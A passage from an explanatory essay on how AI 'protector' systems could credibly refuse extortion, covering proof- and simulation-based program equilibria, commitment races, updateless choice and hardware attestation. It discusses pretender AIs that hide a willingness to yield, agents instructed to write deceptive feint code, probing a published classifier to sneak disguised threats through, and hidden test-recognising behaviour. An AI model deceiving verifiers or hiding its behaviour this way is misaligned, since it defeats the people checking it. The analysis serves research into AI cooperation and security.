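    if can_prove(alice_code, "alice follows through after a refusal"):
        return PAY
    return REFUSE
```

This version refuses if Alice might be bluffing and gives in if she is certain to follow through. It loses less than the constant program against a threat that is already certain to be carried out, but it encourages such threats, because Alice can make it give in by rewriting her code so that her follow-through is easy to prove. It is also harder to analyse. To predict its output, Alice must work out how it will evaluate her program, which may depend on how her program evaluates it. The constant program avoids this circularity, and its output doesn't depend on Alice's code.

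Even if a program always takes the same action, an adversary that reads its source code can prove this only if it searches for long enough proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of a program that searches for proofs of at most ten characters. It cannot discover that an opponent which always defects will defect, because the proof takes more than ten characters. A limit of a billion characters is more than enough.

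### Reading by proof

The quickest way to read another program is to search its code for particular words, but this method is easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament for programs that could read each other, in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a certain word. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words that other entries were looking for and defected anyway.

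A proof is much harder to fake. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced programs that cooperate after proving something about the opponent's behaviour, however the opponent's code is written. Critch and colleagues study a version with a limited proof search, now usually called DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". In the game with the $3 gift, cooperating means giving the $3 and defecting means taking the $1.

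```
def dupoc(other_code):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves "other cooperates with dupoc":
            return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

The program checks whether any text up to the limit *k* is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate. If the opponent always cooperates, a short proof exists, and DupocBot finds it and cooperates. If the opponent always defects, no valid proof exists, so DupocBot defects when the search ends. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after finding a proof, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

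Two copies of the program will cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, about 95 per cent guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone can establish this much by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so the copies find it and cooperate. Critch had earlier shown that a version of the theorem still holds when the proof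 search has a length limit.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, Ψ, is "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". If Ψ has a proof, the programs can verify that it does and combine this fact with Ψ to prove that both cooperate. Once they find that proof, they cooperate. A proof of Ψ would therefore lead both programs to cooperate, which is what Ψ means. This argument is itself a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

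When two copies of a program try to prove things about each other's source code, they cannot loop forever, because each searches a finite list of possible proofs instead of running the other. If a copy doesn't find the proof it needs, it takes its default action.

What a program does by default, when its proof search fails, can decide the result. Critch and colleagues also describe CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier than DupocBot. The same self-fulfilling reasoning makes two copies of DupocBot cooperate. Alice's default matters to Bob because her program threatens him unless it can prove that he will refuse, so he has to be readable to be safe. If it threatened him only after proving that he will yield, an unreadable protector would be safe too. Her best default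 depends on whether she thinks the probability that an unreadable protector will yield is above her cut-off.

### Reading by simulation

Instead of searching for a proof, a program can run the other program and check what it does. The naive version loops forever, because if each program starts by running the other, the copy it runs will start by running a copy of the first, and so on.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with a small amount of chance. His program cooperates straight away with a small probability, written ε (epsilon), and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. With ε set at 5 per cent, it looks like this:

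```
def grounded(other_code):
    with probability 0.05:
        return COOPERATE
    return run(other_code, against = grounded_code)
```

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs another copy of the first. Each copy has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running anything, so the chain ends after 20 copies on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of going beyond 100. The last copy cooperates, so the copy that ran it cooperates too, and so on back to the original program. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

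Ending the chain exposes the program to a small risk of exploitation. It cooperates 5 per cent of the time against an opponent that always defects, whereas DupocBot never does. Lowering ε reduces this risk but makes the chains longer.

Chains of simulations also become unmanageable with three or more players. If every copy runs two others 95 per cent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number keeps growing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many levels of simulation there will be. Each simulated program receives a shorter remainder of the list, so all of them reach the end together. Several protectors and threateners that all simulated one another would need something similar.

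Alice can easily simulate Bob's constant program, because it refuses at once without running anything else. But she learns only how it responds to the demand she tried, while a proof can cover every demand. A program that only pretends to be firm could also refuse during the simulation and give in to a real threat, if it could tell the two apart.

### What the machine-checked proofs settle

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory of proof-based programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models.

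It settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. The proof uses a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it must be the one that defects, whatever the limit on the search. In the game with the $3 gift, DupocBot gets $4 and CupodBot gets nothing. A program that cooperates by default can therefore be exploited even when it can read its opponent's entire code.

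Two of the 36 possible pairings among the eight programs in the main analysis remain undecided. In both, DupocBot would have to prove within its length limit that some other search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that when a search for proofs of up to *k* characters fails, its failure cannot always be proved within *k* characters. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate and the proof wrong, so the program defects. If that failure could be proved within the limit, a proof that the program defects would also exist within the limit, and the search would have found it.

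A protector that refuses by default may still leave an adversary unable to verify that it will refuse. Suppose Bob's program pays only after it finds a proof that an offer is an honest sale. It may refuse every threat because the search always fails, but Alice then has to prove that the search fails, and her own limit on proof length may be too short for that. She could raise the limit or repeat Bob's entire search, but the time needed to check every possible proof grows exponentially with the limit. A program that rejects the demand before starting any search avoids this problem.

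### Deciding what counts as yielding

A protector that refused everything would be easy to verify but not very useful. A useful protector has to buy electricity, exchange data and make agreements with other systems, so it needs a way to distinguish a threat from a fair trade.

One test for a threat is whether refusing would leave the protector's side worse off than if the other party had never approached it. Bob loses nothing by declining Alice's offer of $1,500 worth of computing time for $1,000. But if she demands $1,000 to leave his property alone and he refuses, he loses $10,000 when she carries out the threat.

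Alice can try to make a threat look like a trade under this test. She could secretly damage Bob's network, then offer to repair it for $1,000. Refusing the repair leaves him no worse off than if she had never offered it. She could set up an apparently unrelated company to sell him insurance against attacks she controls. Or she could offer him a $100 component for $1,100 and let him learn from others what happens to customers who decline. Some honest cases are hard to classify too, such as a supplier that will stop deliveries unless Bob accepts a higher price.

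Such cases cannot be settled from Bob's code alone, because the right answer depends on outside facts, such as who damaged the network. Alice may be able to prove that his program refuses every offer it classifies as a threat, but the program could still misclassify a threat as a trade.

Publishing the code also helps her find a disguised demand that gets past Bob's classifier, because she can run the classifier on her own computer as often as she likes without risking a refusal. Suppose one in a thousand of the disguised demands she can invent would get through. If she sent Bob one at random, the probability of his paying would be 0.1 per cent, far below her cut-off. But if she first tests 3,000 in private, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. She then sends only that one. A low average error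 rate is therefore little protection against an adversary that has the code.

A stricter rule leaves fewer exceptions. Bob's program could buy only from a fixed list of suppliers, at close to the market price, and only after the goods have arrived. Alice could verify this rule quickly and would find it harder to disguise a demand. But Bob would lose some good trades with suppliers not on the list. A daily purchase limit of $50 would also cap what she could earn from a successful disguise.

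The rule has to cover indirect payments as well. A protector that never transfers computing capacity to a threatener could still yield in other ways:

- It could overpay a company that the threatener owns.
- It could reveal a password, or stop guarding a server so that the threatener can take it.
- It could ask its developer or another AI system to pay.
- It could create a new program without the rule, or edit its own code.

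A list of functions that the program must not call can leave something out, as the Italian freeze on ransom payments left out the family's friends. Specifying the result is safer, for example by requiring that no action of the protector give the threatener more than it would have had without the threat. But it is much harder to prove that the program meets this requirement, because the proof needs a model of everything the protector's actions might lead to.

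### The limits of verification

Alice cannot have a general-purpose checker that reads source code and correctly reports, for every protector, whether it ever yields. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, no procedure can correctly answer a question about what programs do for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

If a checker could determine whether any given program will ever yield, it could also determine whether any given program finishes. For any program *X* that contains no instruction to yield, we can write a new program that runs *X* and then yields. The new program yields exactly when *X* finishes, so the checker would reveal whether *X* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

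The theorem applies to programs with no limit on their memory or running time. For a program with fixed limits, a checker could in principle try every case, but there are usually far too many. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, count undecidability among the main practical obstacles to program equilibrium.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the short proof that Bob's one-line program refuses. A checker can also be both useful and always right if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Alice's program works this way, since it treats any protector it cannot analyse as one that might pay. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot gives no reward to opponents whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled for it to verify their cooperation. Alice would treat a genuine refuser with tangled code the same way,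 so its developer has good reason to write code that is easy to prove things about.

The developer could also publish a proof that the protector refuses threats along with its code, so the threatener would only have to check it. Checking a proof is quick, but the time needed to find one by searching through every possible text grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues note that two copies of DupocBot finish in a fraction of a second if the first text each one tries happens to be the right proof.

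Another way around Rice's theorem is to check what a program reads. Cooper and colleagues needed to know whether a program's output depended on certain private random numbers, which no procedure can decide in general. They instead checked whether the program accessed the numbers, which is easy to observe while it runs. If the program never reads them, its output cannot depend on them. The check is stricter than necessary, because it also flags programs that read the numbers without using them.

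A developer could apply the same idea to threats by splitting the protector into two programs. One would read incoming messages and handle ordinary trade. The other would control the resources a threatener is most likely to demand, and would have no access to messages or to anything the first program concluded from them. Alice could then verify that no threat can reach the second program, without knowing how the first one classifies offers. The protector could no longer trade those resources, even when a trade would benefit the people it guards.

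Current AI systems are far from this because their behaviour comes mostly from neural networks, which are very large tables of numbers adjusted by training. Lin and colleagues describe such networks as opaque to other agents, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large one. If Bob published his network's numbers, Alice could run it on any demand, but she would not have a proof that it always refuses. A small conventional program with final control over the contested resources would be easier to verify than the network it constrains.

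### Language models as readers of code

Alice does not need a proof if she can get a good enough estimate. Language models can read code and predict what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how accurate these predictions are. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and then ran the strategies to check the answers.

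To prevent the models from relying on helpful names and comments, they also tested them on two altered versions of the code. The masked version had no comments and used uninformative labels in place of names such as that of a well-known strategy. The obfuscated version replaced every name with a random string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct on 88 per cent of the masked programs and 84.2 per cent of the obfuscated ones. The models were significantly less accurate on programs that use randomness.

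How such a reader affects deterrence depends on the threatener's cut-off. Suppose 60 of 100 protectors are genuine refusers, 40 are pretenders, and Alice's reader identifies each kind correctly 88 per cent of the time.

| The reader's prediction | Genuine refusers | Pretenders | Share that would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will refuse | 52.8 | 4.8 | 8% |
| Will yield | 7.2 | 35.2 | 83% |

If Alice always carries out her threats, her cut-off is one third, so she leaves the first group alone and threatens the second. Without the reader she would threaten all 100, since 40 per cent of them would yield. The reader therefore protects 88 per cent of the genuine refusers, but the other 12 per cent still suffer the harm. If she instead walks away after a refusal and loses only $50, her cut-off is about 5 per cent, and she threatens both groups. She would leave the first group alone only if the reader's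 accuracy were about 93 per cent or higher.

This calculation assumes that pretenders are no harder to read than genuine refusers, but a pretender's developer would be trying to mislead the reader, unlike the people who wrote the 239 strategies. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to maximise their score, and some to use deception where it helped. GPT-4o then classified the programs. Only the agents told to use deception made significant use of feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent. These agents did not score much better than their opponents, but a pretender only has to pass as a genuine refuser.

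Newer models have surpassed all of those tested and would probably read the same strategies more accurately. They would also be better at writing misleading code, so the improvement helps AIs that only pretend they won't yield as well as AIs that make threats.

Proofs avoid this contest. The agents that Duclaux and colleagues used predicted how programs would behave and also wrote proofs that Lean could check. Alice would not have to trust the model that wrote such a proof, even if Bob's developer had supplied it, because a false statement has no valid proof in a sound system. She would still have to examine exactly what the proof establishes. A proof that Bob's program never calls its payment function would give her little assurance if a second function could release the same computing capacity.

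## Whether mutual transparency favours the protector or the threatener

A threatener that reads the protector's source code may find proof that the protector will refuse. But if the protector can also read the threatener's code, it may find proof that the threatener will carry out its threat, which is a reason to give in. Baumann describes both possibilities in *Factors of extortion scenarios* and finds them equally plausible at first sight, so he sees no obvious winner.

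### Two stable outcomes

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between two programs. As before, she demands $1,000, and carrying out the threat costs her $500 and him $10,000. Alice's fixed program threatens Bob regardless of his code, and carries out the threat if he refuses. Her responsive program threatens him only if his program would pay. Bob's fixed program always refuses. His responsive program refuses if that would stop Alice from threatening him, and pays if she would threaten him anyway.

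| | Bob always refuses | Bob responds to Alice's program |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always threatens | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| Alice responds to Bob's program | no threat, 0 for both | no threat, 0 for both |

If Alice always threatens and Bob is responsive, he pays her $1,000. Neither can do better by switching, because Alice would give up the $1,000 if she became responsive, and Bob would lose $10,000 instead of $1,000 if he always refused. If Bob always refuses and Alice is responsive, she makes no threat, and this outcome is stable for the reasons given earlier. If both are responsive, Alice again makes no threat, but this outcome is not stable, because she could switch to always threatening and collect $1,000.

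Visible code does not remove the outcome in which Bob pays. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of definite actions is stable in an ordinary game, it stays stable when programs can read each other, because each player can submit a program that always takes its action.

The worst result comes from two fixed programs. Alice presses the button, and together they lose $10,500 in a dispute over $1,000.

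Whether a fixed program is worth that risk depends on what the other side has already done. Alice gains on average from a fixed threat if more than a third of the protectors she meets are responsive, the same cut-off as before. For Bob, suppose that some threateners have already fixed their programs and the rest will choose after reading his. If he is responsive, all of them will threaten him, and he loses $1,000 each time. If he always refuses, he loses $10,000 to each threatener that has already fixed its program and nothing to the others. Refusing is better for him only if fewer than one threatener in ten has already fixed its program.

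So threatening leaves Alice better off on average even if she meets a refusal almost two times in three, while refusing leaves Bob better off only if he meets a fixed threat less than one time in ten. If each payment leads to further demands and so costs him $5,000 in total, refusing is better for him even if he meets a fixed threat up to half the time.

### When one side reads better than the other

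Baumann also mentions an argument that the side that is worse at predicting has the advantage. Suppose Alice, the threatener, can read Bob's program but he cannot read hers. A commitment he cannot see will not change what he does, so she gains nothing by making one. Bob can commit to refusing, knowing that she will read his commitment and leave him alone. If only Bob can read the other's program, Alice has the advantage, because she can commit to her threat knowing that he will read it and give in.

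The discussion in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to a game that one participant identifies as chicken. The player that cannot predict chooses the aggressive move because its opponent will foresee this and back down. Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, calls this the paradox of omniscience. He considers the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including chicken, a player that can foresee its opponent's choice does worse than the opponent, which gets its own favourite outcome.

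Brams notes that in these games the weaker player must know that its opponent can predict it. If Bob does not know that Alice can read his code, he has no reason to expect his refusal to deter her, and he may prefer a program that gives in.

Bob must also be hard to influence in other ways, because even if he cannot read Alice's code, he can read a message saying that she has rigged the button, perhaps with a video of the wiring. If his program takes such evidence into account, she can still influence him. A developer could prevent this with the split program described earlier, in which the part that controls the contested resources receives no messages. Duclaux and colleagues treat what each program can see of the other as a design choice, so a developer might also deliberately make the view one-way. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, but they tested the prisoner's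 dilemma, where neither player makes threats.

The argument also assumes that Alice chooses the best response to the program she has read. If she rigged her button before reading it, Bob's refusal comes too late to deter her.

This raises the question of whether the better predictor can simply decline to look. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In one of their examples, the reader chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right:

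| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | reader 0, other 3 | reader 1, other 2 |
| Down | reader 2, other 1 | reader 0, other 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the reader does, so the reader chooses down and gets 2. When the reader can simulate the other player, a second outcome becomes stable, even if simulation is optional and uses up none of the reader's payoff. In that outcome, the other player chooses right, knowing that the reader will see this and reply with up, and the reader gets 1 instead of 2.

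Declining to look would restore the better outcome only if the other player believed that the reader wasn't looking. The policy is also hard to keep up, because looking takes no effort and would help if the other player ever chose right by mistake. A strong predictor could instead look and then ignore what it saw, since it can always act as a player with less information would, but it would also have to prove that it was ignoring what it saw.

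A threatener could use the same escape against a protector. Alice could make her threat automatic before reading Bob's code and show him that she had done so. She would then have to guess again how many protectors are responsive, and would lose $500 whenever she met one that always refuses.

### When simulating an opponent helps or harms

Kovařík and colleagues initially hoped that simulation could make up for a lack of trust. In their main example, a saver considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal everything. If she can't simulate the AI, she declines. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is a stable outcome in which the company makes the AI dishonest 7 per cent of the time, and she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company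 gains $25,000.

They prove more generally that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any available without it, provided it requires few enough resources. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, however, simulation can help only the player who simulates.

Mutual transparency can also hurt both parties. In another example, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, but one of them will keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the other partner can simulate how the first chooses the password, it can steal the money. The first partner foresees this and declines to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

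Threats are different because the effect of simulation depends on which outcome the players would otherwise have reached. Kovařík and colleagues group the threat game with chicken and similar games, which generally have two stable outcomes, one favouring each player. If simulation is subsidised so that one player always simulates the other, only the outcome favouring the simulated player remains, because that player in effect moves first. The protector and the threatener therefore each want to be the one simulated.

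Publishing a protector's code may not be enough to deter threats, because a threatener may have no reason to read it. Suppose Alice can threaten Bob, the protector, and reading his code costs her one dollar. The outcome in which she threatens and he pays is stable. She gains nothing by reading the code if she already expects him to pay, and if she threatens him without reading it, he loses less by paying than by refusing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that outcomes of this kind survive even when reading is free. A developer might therefore also offer, for example, a small reward to any system that checks the proof of refusal before dealing with the protector.

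These results leave out Alice's strongest move, carrying out a threat at a loss, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always makes its best reply. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely the results apply. They also assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and that only one player can simulate the other.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers AI agents that jointly simulate their interaction before they act. It finds that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, which can support better or worse outcomes than the original game. It predicts that joint simulation would usually help in practice, because players would take part only if they expected to gain. This prediction is less reassuring for a protector, since a threatener could also decline to take part and make its threat without the simulation.

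### Commitment races

A commitment influences only a party that learns of it before fixing its own policy, so both sides have reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*, which considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected results. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, no matter how the threat came about, and it threatens anyone who seems likely to give in. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

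Here, "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If Alice rigged her button a year after Bob committed to refusing, but had learned nothing about him, his refusal could not have deterred her.

Agents commit early, while they know little, because learning more can make them easier to exploit. Bob would choose a better policy if he first studied threats and the systems likely to make them. But if he discovers that Alice is certain to carry out her threat, giving in becomes his better option, and she can take advantage of that. Even working out what she will probably do might change his decision. Both sides would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing before it knows much.

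Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

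A protector could face a similar problem if it had committed to a rule that treated a supplier's price rise as extortion and the supplier had also committed to its new price.

Fixed demands also tend to be large. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) models two players dividing something valuable. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a share, and if their committed shares add up to more than the whole, they get nothing. In a single round, any player who commits demands everything. A smaller demand that still exceeds the player's existing share would clash with the opponent's commitments just as often, and would gain less when the opponent is flexible. Baumann points out that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure, and Alice has a similar incentive. If Bob is certain to choose the smaller loss, she can demand $9,900 instead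 of $1,000.

Pei finds more moderate behaviour when the players meet repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next. If the players are patient and making a commitment reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to a half share in almost every round. A protector could hope that repeated dealings would restrain a rival too, but losing half of the protected people's resources to an extortionist would still be a poor outcome.

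Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would become a serious problem. He thought AI systems might be more prone to them than people because they can bind themselves by editing their own code and can more easily prove that they have done so. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes a possible arms race in commitments between competing AI assistants.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about superintelligent AI, proposed that an agent should not simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. This stops the rival from influencing the choice, but the two commitments may still conflict. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

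### Choosing a policy before any threat arrives

A protector might avoid the race by choosing its response as if it had not yet heard of any threat. Decision theorists call such a choice updateless, because later observations do not change the agent's policy.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein discuss an AI researcher who can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to a wealthy AI system, and the same amount to the researcher, unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying $100 million looks better than losing $150 million. But a system that compares whole policies recognizes that a policy of paying attracts the virus, so it adopts a policy of refusing and keeps to it even if it sees the virus.

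In a harder version, the researcher obtains the system's original code before the system can modify itself. If the system considers only the physical effects of its decision, it sees no point in binding itself, because nothing it does can change the stolen copy. Soares and Fallenstein want it to reason that the copy runs the same algorithm and will reach the same decision, so resolving to refuse makes the copy refuse too. They add that nobody had yet formalised this kind of reasoning satisfactorily.

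Refusing wins in these examples because the researcher acts only when confident of payment. If Bob faces a mixture of threateners, updateless choice brings back the earlier calculation, so he should refuse if he initially expects fewer than one in ten to have already fixed its threat, and pay otherwise. His initial beliefs determine the policy, and being updateless makes him stick to it.

Alice can be updateless too. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updateless agents can avoid commitments that overlook some basic contingency, but still have reason to keep their decisions independent of each other's. Suppose Alice initially expects half of all protectors to yield, and Bob initially expects 95 per cent of threateners to respect a refusal. Each estimates that it will do best with a fixed program, and together they end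 up $10,500 worse off. More intelligence would not necessarily prevent this, because the mistake is in what they believed about each other before they met.

In the protector's favour, two protectors that refuse all threats never clash with each other, whereas a fixed threat clashes with every fixed refusal. Blind threats therefore become less profitable as refusers become more common, and they lose Alice money on average once refusers exceed the two-thirds share calculated earlier. Developers that adopt refusal early and publicly could make it safer for later adopters. DiGiovanni also thinks that capable AI systems will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

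Another objection to updateless choice is that it sacrifices the benefits of learning. Bob might commit to refusing threats while he guards only money, and later have to guard a hospital. He cannot avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on what he had learned, including the fact that Alice has rigged her button.

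Defenders of updateless choice answer that it does not require ignorance. Bob can learn anything, as long as he responds to each fact as his earlier self would have wanted. He could plan to reconsider his policy if he takes charge of a hospital, but not if he receives a threat. However, this plan covers only the changes he foresees, and Alice could exploit it by waiting to threaten him until he guards the hospital.

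Bob could also yield to threats at random 33 per cent of the time. Alice would then lose an average of $5 by threatening him (0.33 × $1,000 − 0.67 × $500), so a threatener that can verify these odds has no reason to threaten him. If one threatens him anyway and always follows through, he loses $7,030 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. If a threatener gives up after a refusal and loses only $50 by doing so, Bob could yield no more than about 5 per cent of the time before threatening him became profitable.

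This method still depends on the threatener reading Bob's policy and responding to it. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect that AI systems will choose bargaining procedures similar enough to prevent clashes if each commits without knowing what the other has done.

A more cautious approach is to make clashes less destructive, since they may still happen. Lin and colleagues mention research on safe Pareto improvements, which are restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off. For example, Alice and Bob might agree that any threat she carries out will destroy only $3,000 of his money and cost her only $200. Both would then lose less if they otherwise behaved as before.

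However, the agreement could change how Alice and Bob behave. With $3,000 at stake, it makes sense for Bob to refuse as long as fewer than one in three threateners has already fixed its threat, rather than one in ten. Alice may expect him to refuse more often and therefore reject the agreement. To persuade her, he would have to prove that he will refuse no more often than he would without it. DiGiovanni finds such proposals promising but sees problems with the incentives to join them and with making the necessary promises credible.

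### A tool for refusals only

Hammond and colleagues warn that enabling AI agents to make credible commitments, so that they can trust each other, may also let them make credible threats. Credible promises can help extortionists too. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. Similarly, Bob has little reason to pay Alice if she might press the button anyway.

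Hammond and colleagues also suggest that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if the people who control the weapons can make credible threats tied to complicated demands. Some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people another reason to hand these decisions to AI.

Protectors would benefit from a tool that could prove refusals but not threats. One way to design it would be to allow only unconditional commitments. Bob could then prove that he will never pay, but Alice could not prove her threat, because she will press the button only if he refuses. However, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes conditional commitments as much more powerful, because they can support the precise promises or threats that a joint venture may need.

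The tool might therefore only let its users rule out some of their own actions in advance, as players do in the commitment games that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes. Bob would rule out paying. But Alice could rule out leaving the button alone if he refuses, which amounts to a threat. The tool would need a further rule that lets users give up the power to hand something over but not the power to refrain from harm.

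Alice could get around that rule by starting the harm herself. She could release a virus that will wipe out Bob's money at midnight unless somebody enters a code, then use the tool to commit to not giving him the code for less than $1,000. Formally, she would only be refusing to hand something over.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also discusses commitment devices that take effect only when several parties consent. Such a device could require consent from anyone whom a commitment might leave worse off than if the parties had never dealt with each other. Alice would then need Bob's consent to commit to withholding the code, but Bob could commit to refusing without hers, because his refusal leaves her with everything she had. To apply this rule, though, the device's operator would have to find out who released the virus, and Alice would try to hide this, as she would when disguising a threat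 as a trade.

Even a tool that worked perfectly would help the protector only if the threatener had nothing equally good. Baumann considers it an open question who gains when both sides can commit themselves, but thinks a side with more ways to do so than its opponent has a clearer advantage. A company that certifies AI systems could refuse to certify threats, but a threatener that can publish its own code and prove that it is running that code would not need the certificate.

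## Proving that the running system is the one that was shown

Even if Alice has checked a proof that Bob's published program refuses every threat, his developer could run a different program. The developer could also run the published program but have a second system make the payments, or replace the published program a week later. The proof can deter Alice only if she believes four things about the system she would actually be threatening.

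| What Alice has to believe | Evidence she could ask for | What a pretender could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The file she inspected is the one running | A signed statement from the hardware, or a mathematical proof of the computation | Physical access to the machine |
| That program controls every relevant action | Network plans, site inspections, a list of who holds which keys | A second system or a person who can also pay |
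| It behaves as inspection suggests | A proof for a short program; tests and internal readings for a neural network | Hidden behaviour, and the ability to recognise a test |
| Nobody will alter or overrule it later | Destroyed keys, compulsory delays, changes that need several parties' consent | A secret override, or pressure on the people who can consent |

All four have to be true. Suppose Alice gives each a 90 per cent chance, treats them as independent, and assumes that Bob yields if any of them is false. Her confidence that he will refuse is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If she always carries out her threats, she is deterred only when she is at least two-thirds sure that he will refuse, so she threatens him and expects to gain about $16. If she would instead walk away after a refusal, losing only $50, she would have to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each of the four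 to be deterred.

### Hashes and signed statements from hardware

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one line of text or a large neural network. Changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash. If Bob's developer publishes the hash of a file, Alice can confirm that she inspected that file, but she can't tell from the hash which file is running.

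Hardware attestation is meant to prove that Bob's machine is running the file Alice inspected. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into a chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine loads its software, the chip calculates the software's hash. Alice sends the chip a random number, and it returns a signed statement containing the hash and her number. She uses the certificate to check the signature, then compares the hash with that of the file she inspected. Her random number prevents Bob from passing off an old statement as new.

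The hash has to cover more than the neural network. The same network can behave differently under different standing instructions, so the chip must also measure the instructions, the tools the network can use and the software that carries its messages. Otherwise a pretender could attest to the right network but add an instruction, in a file the chip does not measure, to give in to a threat if lives are at stake.

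Attestation is already commercially available and slows a system down very little. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* recommends it to anyone who needs to show an auditor that a computation ran in a controlled environment, but only within the limits that the manufacturer declares. Nvidia does not claim that its H100, a chip widely used for AI, resists sophisticated physical attacks. People with physical access to a machine have defeated attestation. *TEE.fail* (2025), for example, forged statements for Intel's server processors that passed verification.

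This weakness is worse for a protector than for most users of the technology. A company that rents computers usually wants protection from the owner of the data centre, who has little reason to attempt a difficult attack on one customer. But Bob's developer may own the machine that signs the statement, and if Bob is a pretender, the developer has a strong reason to forge the statement. The developer could move the machine to a building run by a neutral party, with seals and cameras, but Alice would then have to trust that party not to take a bribe.

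### Proving the computation itself

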